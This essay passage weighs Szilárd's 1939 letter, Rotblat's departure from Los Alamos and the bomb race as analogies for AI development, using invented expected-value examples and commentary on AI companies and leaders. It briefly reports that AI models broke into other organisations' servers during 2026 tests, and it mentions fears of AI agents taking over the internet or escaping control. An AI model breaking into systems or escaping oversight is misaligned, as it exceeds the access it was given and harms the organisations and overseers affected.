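The German government decided against a crash programme in 1942. Belfield gives three reasons: the physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years; Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere in the war; and Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. Speer recalled that Hitler did not like the idea of turning the earth he ruled into a glowing star. Heisenberg realised after the war that the physicists could have used the reactor result of April 1942 to argue for a much larger effort. They didn't, and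 an accident then wrecked the reactor.

The German forecast was a good one. The Americans took 34 months from Groves's appointment to the first test. At that pace, a German programme started in June 1942 would have produced a bomb in April 1945, a few weeks before Germany surrendered. Germany could hardly have kept up that pace while Allied aircraft were bombing its factories. But it had been working on uranium since 1939, and an all-out effort begun in 1941 would have been a real danger, which nobody in New York in 1939 could have ruled out.

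Einstein later regretted signing. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to develop a bomb, "I would have done nothing". He could not have known in 1939 that they would fail, so his statement is compatible with having been right to sign, though people often quote it as a confession of error. If Wellerstein is correct about the letter, Einstein was also blaming himself for more than he had caused.

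One of Belfield's readers accused him of hindsight bias. The reader asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been true, and argued that scepticism isn't obviously the right response when a rival's intentions are so uncertain and one possible outcome is that Hitler gets the bomb first. Belfield replied that his essay says the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", to join a project meant to deter Germany, and added that what they did between 1939 and 1942 was defensible. This is a large concession, since the essay's subtitle calls the Einstein letter a tragedy. Another reader suggested that the tragic part was carrying on after the German programme had stopped.

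### Starting at 30 per cent, continuing at 1 per cent

Someone can be right to start a programme and wrong to finish it, even if their values never change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a German bomb would do 100 units of harm if the Allies had none, and that an American bomb would prevent three quarters of this by deterring Hitler. Suppose also that starting an American programme does 2 units of harm by spreading dangerous knowledge, and that finishing it does another 8 by starting an arms race.

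Suppose a German bomb would cause a loss of 100 units, which American deterrence would reduce to 25, and building an American bomb would itself cause a loss of 10. If the chance of a German bomb is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 30 units without an American bomb and 17.5 with one (10 plus 30 per cent of 25), so it is right to start building. If the chance falls to 1 per cent after 2 of the 10 units have been incurred, the expected total loss is 10.25 units if the work continues and 3 if it stops (2 plus 1 per cent of 100), so the work should stop. With these numbers, it is worth finishing only while the chance is above about 11 per cent.

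Ord accepts that racing may provoke the rival. He thinks signs of the American work caused some minor acceleration in Germany and so probably made a German bomb more likely. If that raised the chance from 30 to 35 per cent, the loss from building would be 18.75 units, still much better than 30. The effect may have been smaller. According to Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), the physicist Walter Gerlach told fellow prisoners in August 1945 that a British officer had asked him what the Germans had known of enemy work on uranium, and that he had answered, "Absolutely nothing." A captive might have had reasons to say so, and a few rumours did reach Germany.

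A more serious objection is that the figure for the harm of building the bomb may be much too low. Someone who thinks the bomb put civilisation at risk might set it at 40 units instead of 10, and then starting would be wrong at 30 per cent. One of Belfield's readers took roughly this position, suggesting that it might be acceptable to lose to a totalitarian regime if that avoided such weapons. The view is consistent, but few people threatened by Hitler would have shared it.

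Now suppose that the people running the programme can check on Germany partway through and will stop if it isn't building a bomb. Seventy per cent of the time they stop after doing 2 units of harm. Otherwise they finish, and the total harm is 35 units. The average harm is 11.9 units, compared with 17.5 for a programme that never checks. Being able to check and stop also lowers the chance of a German bomb above which starting is justified, from 13 per cent to 3 per cent.

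This is probably the best defence of the 1939 letter, which asked for little more than a start on the work. But the defence relies on somebody checking later whether the work should continue, and on the answer affecting what happens next.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Allies were slow to find out how far the German project had got. Ord is puzzled by how little the Americans and British spied on it, given how much effort they put into sabotaging its heavy water. Without information, some leading American scientists feared in late 1942, when the Chicago reactor had just started up, that Germany had been running a reactor for years and could use its radioactive waste to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 they were studying which substances would make the best poison for the United States to use. They dropped the idea after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it.

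The evidence improved only gradually. An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the armies into Italy, where the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick guessed that a German bomb would take at least ten years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The mission regarded this as inconclusive, which was reasonable because neither man had worked for the Germans. The museum's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that in November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, decided from evidence his team had found in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one in a reasonable time.

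Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, claims that Churchill's government knew for well over a year that Germany would have no bomb, but let the Americans keep working without telling them. If he is right, Britain's silence did more to keep the race going than Szilárd's letter did. "Knew" may be too strong, though, because intelligence that a rival has stopped is rarely certain, and officials had good reason to fear being wrong.

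Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, resigned when he learned towards the end of that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before. He told an interviewer, in a transcript at the National Security Archive, that he could see from the beginning that his reason for coming didn't really justify his being there. He stayed because he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. In the example's terms, he kept working while the chance of a German bomb was small but uncertain, and left when it fell to almost nothing.

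Accounts differ about what Rotblat learned and how. The New York Review of Books says that Groves presumably told James Chadwick, the head of the British team, what Alsos had found, and that Chadwick told Rotblat. One of Belfield's readers, citing Rotblat's recollections from 1985, says that Rotblat relied on information every scientist at Los Alamos had. Digital Commonwealth's description of another interview says he left because he realised the American bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. That different reason supports the same decision, because a bomb that came too late couldn't deter Hitler.

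If the information really was available to everyone, those who stayed are harder to excuse. Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to leave over it. Security officials threatened him with arrest if he told his colleagues why he was going, and he agreed to say he wanted to be nearer his family. So the others did not hear the argument from the one person who had acted on it. Some of them had found new reasons to continue, such as ending the war with Japan. Those might have been good reasons, but they were separate from the fear of a German bomb, and anyone who had joined because of Hitler needed to think the decision through again.

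Szilárd stayed too, and had doubts in the spring of 1945. Sending the 1939 letter is easier to defend than continuing to work on the bomb through the winter of 1944–45, although his leaving by then would have changed very little.

Checking on a rival's programme works best when only one side can do it. Ord thinks some American scientists might have stopped if they had learned in 1942 that Germany was giving up. But he also thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own programme instead of cutting it back if they had known then how much the Americans were about to do.

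## How far does the case carry over to AI?

Ord studied the bomb because people know so little about how AI and other powerful new technologies will develop. He listed the main differences between the two cases: in 2022 the world was not on the brink of total war, AI was not a weapon, and companies or even open academic groups might build it instead of competing governments. He thought that even without these differences, events might not go the same way twice, because so much depends on chance. He recommends treating the history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map. On this advice, people can take Szilárd's story as a reminder to check whether a rival is racing, but not as evidence that one is.

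Six features matter most to the three readings:

| Feature | The bomb, 1939–45 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mainly companies |
| What it is | A weapon | A general tool with military uses |
| War | Most of the builders were at war | The United States and China are not at war with each other |
| Rivals | Almost invisible | Products are visible, unreleased models are not |
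| Key knowledge | Two people before fission, many soon after | Thousands of people at several companies |
| Source of danger | Mainly an enemy's use | Hostile use and loss of control |

### Companies instead of governments

Ord names about a dozen people who may each have changed how the bomb was used or when it was ready, in some cases by a year or more. Lyman Briggs could delay the American work for months by locking away a British report, because the United States had only one programme. When several AI companies compete, a manager like Briggs mostly makes his own company lose its lead. Competition therefore weakens all three readings, since each assumes that one well-placed person can make a large difference.

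The dissent reading changes most when applied to AI. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the American military use them for "all lawful purposes". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI then took the business. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos didn't stop the bomb, and even a whole company's refusal didn't keep AI from the Pentagon. But AI companies have customers who can protest, which Szilárd did not. Some users of OpenAI's ChatGPT cancelled their subscriptions in protest, and Claude became the most popular app.

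### A general tool in peacetime

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that a more powerful bomb is simply more dangerous, whereas a more capable self-driving car is also safer. In other cases AI helps both attackers and defenders. Hackers can use it to find holes in software, and the software's makers can use it to find and fix them first. Barak thinks it is unclear which side gains more.

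This weakens the backfire reading, because a warning that speeds up AI also brings its benefits forward. It also makes secrecy more harmful. Fermi's graphite measurement was useful mainly for building a reactor, but a company that withholds a model good at finding software flaws also withholds it from the people who could fix them. One answer is to share such a model only with selected companies, much as Szilárd proposed in 1935 to share dangerous results only with trusted colleagues. Amodei told Bloomberg, in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), that some companies with early access to a model had called it a super weapon and asked him not to release it.

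People who object to AI also have a harder request to make than Szilárd did. His 1945 petition concerned one weapon and one decision, but they have to say which of AI's many uses should stop and who should stop them.

Ord hoped that the arms-race dynamic would be weaker without a total war. The historian Richard Rhodes partly supported this in 2023, when he said that the bomb was essentially inevitable but that fear of Germany had sped up the programme. AI has moved fast without a war, so the lack of one is less reassuring than it looked in 2022. If commercial competition drives most of that speed, the backfire reading applies less strongly to AI, because a warning about a foreign rival adds less to the pace. But a person who gives such a warning also has a weaker excuse than Szilárd, who could point to Hitler.

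### Visible rivals and shared knowledge

During the war, as Rhodes explained, the only way to learn about the German programme was through a spy or informant inside it. Today anyone can try a rival company's released models, but its unreleased ones are harder to judge. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's servers, and that one of them was "even more capable" than its newest product and still in internal testing.

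People can therefore be sure that rivals exist but not how far ahead they are. This makes a purely imaginary race like the missile gap less likely. It doesn't necessarily slow a real race, because, as Ord argues, news that a rival is close usually speeds the race up and news that a rival is far behind slows it down. Belfield's advice to find out about rivals works best when they turn out to be weak.

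Secrets are harder to keep when many people know them. Only Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction before the discovery of fission, and Landau, who had the idea in 1934, did little with it. Once many people can publish a result, the one who worries least decides for everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

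Suppose a result is too dangerous to publish, and each person who has it has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 14 per cent with three people and 64 per cent with twenty. If three people instead vote and follow the majority, the chance of publication falls to 0.7 per cent. Ord notes that Fermi, Szilárd and Teller did this in March 1939, but Joliot-Curie, in Paris, had no vote. Szilárd's secrecy campaign is therefore a poor model for AI unless everyone who could publish takes part in the decision.

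### When the technology itself is the danger

ABC News divides the feared AI disasters into two kinds, a superintelligent system taking control of people and a hostile state or group misusing AI. Szilárd's fear of Hitler belongs with the second kind. But the bomb's makers also had a fear of the first kind, which Ord describes at some length.

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller realized that a bomb would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on Earth. He wondered whether it might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. When Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, Compton thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The physicists did more calculations and concluded that it couldn't happen. They were right, but Ord isn't satisfied with how they checked. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and they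 had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. Ord would have liked a separate team whose job was to argue against going ahead. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test exploded with three times the expected force, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

Compton's remark shows why this feature matters more than the others. The case for building the bomb first was that an American bomb could deter a German one. But if the danger is that nobody can control AI, a second uncontrolled system protects no one from the first. So the backfire reading is much stronger for AI than for the bomb, at least for people who think loss of control is likely. Those who think the main danger is a hostile government with AI it can control are closer to Szilárd's position in 1939, and can use his defence.

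The foresight reading is weaker for AI. Physicists could work out roughly how large a bomb would be before anyone had made one, and Barak contrasts this with how little anyone can predict about future AI systems. A reader of his essay compared modern AI to discovering fission before Galileo or Newton. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reports that Amodei himself acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. In 1939 Szilárd could test his fear in an afternoon by looking for neutrons. The closest AI equivalent may be the incidents of July 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The incidents made an old worry more concrete, but some observers noted that people had switched off some of the safeguards, and nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe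 from them.

Dissenting scientists have a better claim to be heard when the technology itself is the danger. Oppenheimer said in 1945 that scientists had no special competence to decide how to use a weapon, which was arguable because that was a question of strategy. But whether an AI system will do what its makers intend is a technical question, and the people who build it know more about that than a president does.

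### $84 billion a year

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield took his threshold for a sprint from the Manhattan Project's peak year, when he says it took 0.4 per cent of GDP. Ord puts that peak at only about 0.05 per cent. Barak puts the project's whole cost at almost 1 per cent of one year's GDP. The government spent nearly all of it in three years, so the average year took about 0.3 per cent, and Belfield's figure for the peak must be much closer to the truth than Ord's.

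His $84 billion a year is 0.4 per cent of $21 trillion. The American economy has since grown to around $30 trillion, which would raise the threshold to about $120 billion. By early 2025, The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* was comparing a round figure of $100 billion a year with the trillion a year that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI would need. The $100 billion figure is between the original threshold and the updated one.

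Private investors can supply such sums. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the opening price valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to d'Ancona. At that price, one company could pay for a year of Belfield's sprint by selling new shares worth about 4 per cent of its value. Neither figure measures total spending in 2026, but American companies together have quite likely passed the threshold without a government project.

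If so, spending is no longer a good warning sign. In 1942, heavy spending would have shown that a government had decided to race. Today, AI companies buy computers partly to run the models they already sell, and several of them pay for similar work, so a large total doesn't show that anyone has started a crash programme to build AGI. Belfield's other signs, such as leading scientists who stop publishing, become more important.

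His argument that a sprint needs scientists to campaign for it is also weaker for AI, because nobody has to persuade Congress to fund the work when investors expect a profit. AI researchers can still refuse to do the work, but if they only keep quiet about foreign rivals, the spending will probably continue.

A national AI programme would also speed things up less than the Manhattan Project did. By Ord's figures, American spending on the bomb rose more than a hundredfold once the government was fully committed. The same increase from $100 billion a year would take AI spending to $10 trillion, about a third of the American economy. A government that took over the AI companies could still make the work more secret, decide who controls the results, and move people and computers from several companies into one project. These changes might matter a good deal, but they would be different in kind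 from the one in 1942.

### Rhodes in 2023 and 2026

Much of what people in AI know about Szilárd comes from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Rhodes in May 2023 (*Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*), Rhodes had not heard that his book was a cult classic among AI researchers. Patel told him that they must see themselves as being at about page 400 of it.

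Rhodes said there was little question that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", and that people had no idea what was coming. He favoured surrounding it with laws, which he thought had worked to some extent for nuclear weapons. He also argued that governments wanted the bomb to increase their power, but that its makers had unintentionally limited what governments could do with war. By his figures, man-made deaths reached 15 million in 1943, then fell to between one and two million a year after 1945 and stayed there. If the bomb caused much of that fall, anyone who favours the backfire reading has to weigh it against the risk of nuclear war, and getting the bomb a decade later might not have been better.

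He sounded calmer by 2026. In The Information's *Visiting Anthropic's Favorite Atomic Author*, he describes speaking to Anthropic's employee book club, which had ordered 100 copies of his book. He was struck most by the "moral panic" over AI, which he thinks greets every new technology. Preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal the devil's excrement, and people later protested against cars. In his view, society slowly adds controls to each technology until it becomes an ordinary part of life.

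These remarks are compatible, because a technology can change the world and still come under control. But his own book is about a technology whose early alarmists were right that it could destroy cities. And any list of past scares includes only those that civilisation survived, so it would look much the same whether or not AI was dangerous. Coal and cars also spread over decades, so his argument is reassuring only if AI leaves enough time for the slow process he describes.

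### Who is Szilárd now?

People who warned about AI before 2015 resemble Szilárd from 1933 to 1938, when he had an idea about a danger but no working example. Katja Grace chose him as a case for that reason. Ord compares the two cases using the word "conservative", which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilárd meant preparing for one. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. AI researchers thought it was conservative to assume that progress would not be faster than expected, while safety experts thought it was conservative to assume that it would be. An important difference is that Szilárd tried to keep his idea secret, while the people who warned about AI published theirs.

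Patel called Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, "basically" the Szilárd of AI. He was thinking of Sutskever's part in a 2012 neural network that was unusually good at recognising pictures, and of his early belief that larger networks could reach human-level intelligence. The comparison covers Szilárd's ability to see what was possible before others did, but leaves out everything he did to prevent it.

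In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei identified with Szilárd rather than Oppenheimer and called for checks and balances on AI. The comparison has some basis. At OpenAI he helped develop the prediction that language models would keep improving with more data and computing power, which he says few people believed at the time. He left because he felt he couldn't trust the company's leaders, and started Anthropic with six others. The Information reports that he puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent chance that Isidor Rabi told Fermi was too large to ignore.

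In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He said "we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI safer. Barak argued in 2023 that pauses were unlikely to make a long-term difference and might let several countries or companies reach the same point at once. Both could be right, since a short delay can be useful without changing what people eventually build.

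Szilárd could only petition the people who ran the project. Amodei runs his company and could stop its work, so his position is closer to General Groves's. He would probably defend continuing by arguing, as he does in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), that the passage to powerful AI is "both turbulent and inevitable". If it is inevitable, one company that stops only removes itself, so he asks other companies and governments to slow down too. Frédéric Joliot-Curie gave much the same reason for continuing to publish in 1939, when he said that an agreement would have to cover every laboratory. In the same essay, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, but a belief that AI is inevitable can also help to bring it about if everyone who holds it keeps building.

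Amodei's critics make different objections. Olson thinks his warning is much too weak. D'Ancona sees "hubris presenting itself as morality" and points out that the share sale made the average employee worth $59 million on paper, though the founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Amodei told Bloomberg that his warnings are not marketing and that he wants society to respond to them. Szilárd's critics could hardly accuse him of marketing, since he had to borrow money for his key experiment. A warning from someone who profits from the technology isn't necessarily less true, but listeners have more reason to check it.

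People who call for a national AI programme usually have the 1939 letter in mind. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the few hundred people who could see what was coming might go down in history like Szilárd, Oppenheimer and Teller, or might be an odd footnote. One critic thought this sounded like a conspiracy theory in which a small group has learned the truth. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) finds that most of his forecasts about computing and energy had held up by May 2026, but not his expectation that the government would respond by tightening security. His proposal that the government take over the leading laboratories goes far beyond the letter's modest requests and is closer to what Vannevar Bush and Groves carried out in 1942, when the British report had given them much better evidence than Szilárd had.

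The researchers who left AI companies in 2026 resemble Rotblat more than Szilárd, who stayed until the end of the war. Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving, but two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that September that the danger to humanity was getting too little attention. Amodei called for a slowdown only days later. The timing doesn't prove that they prompted it, but Szilárd never got such a quick response from Truman. Posner had made his comparison with the Manhattan Project in August, before the two spoke.

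### Arguing from one life

Writers with different views about AI can each find support in Szilárd's career, because he did so many different things. Someone who wants a national programme can cite the letter to Roosevelt of August 1939, while someone who wants scientists to speak out can cite his petition of July 1945. Suppose his career contains six well-known episodes, and each has an even chance of supporting some lesson that a writer already believes. The chance that at least one supports it is 98 per cent, so citing that episode tells readers almost nothing about whether the lesson is true. To learn more from the case, a writer would have to say in advance which episode resembles the present and why, and then accept what happened in it.

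The number of people who cite Szilárd is also weak evidence that the comparison fits AI. Belfield, Patel, Tallarita and Anthropic's book club all read the same book by Rhodes, so their agreement that the bomb is the right comparison comes partly from their shared reading. Rhodes is a gifted storyteller, and his Szilárd is a refugee who has an idea at a traffic light and later shakes Fermi's hand on what he calls a black day. People remember a life like that for reasons that have little to do with how well it fits AI.

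Ord also notes that his list of influential people favours those whose actions historians could easily observe and those who turned out to have large effects, so it doesn't show how much influence a concerned and dedicated person could have expected beforehand. This is less of a problem where his study compares countries, because five major powers tried to build the bomb, so he can see what happened when different people faced the same physics.

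He also warns against relying too heavily on the bomb as an analogy, and suggests looking at radar, the code-breaking at Bletchley Park, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome. Semiconductors may be a closer match to AI, since many competing companies improved them gradually over decades. Fewer people use them as an analogy, probably in part because their history has no dramatic event like Szilárd's letter to Roosevelt.
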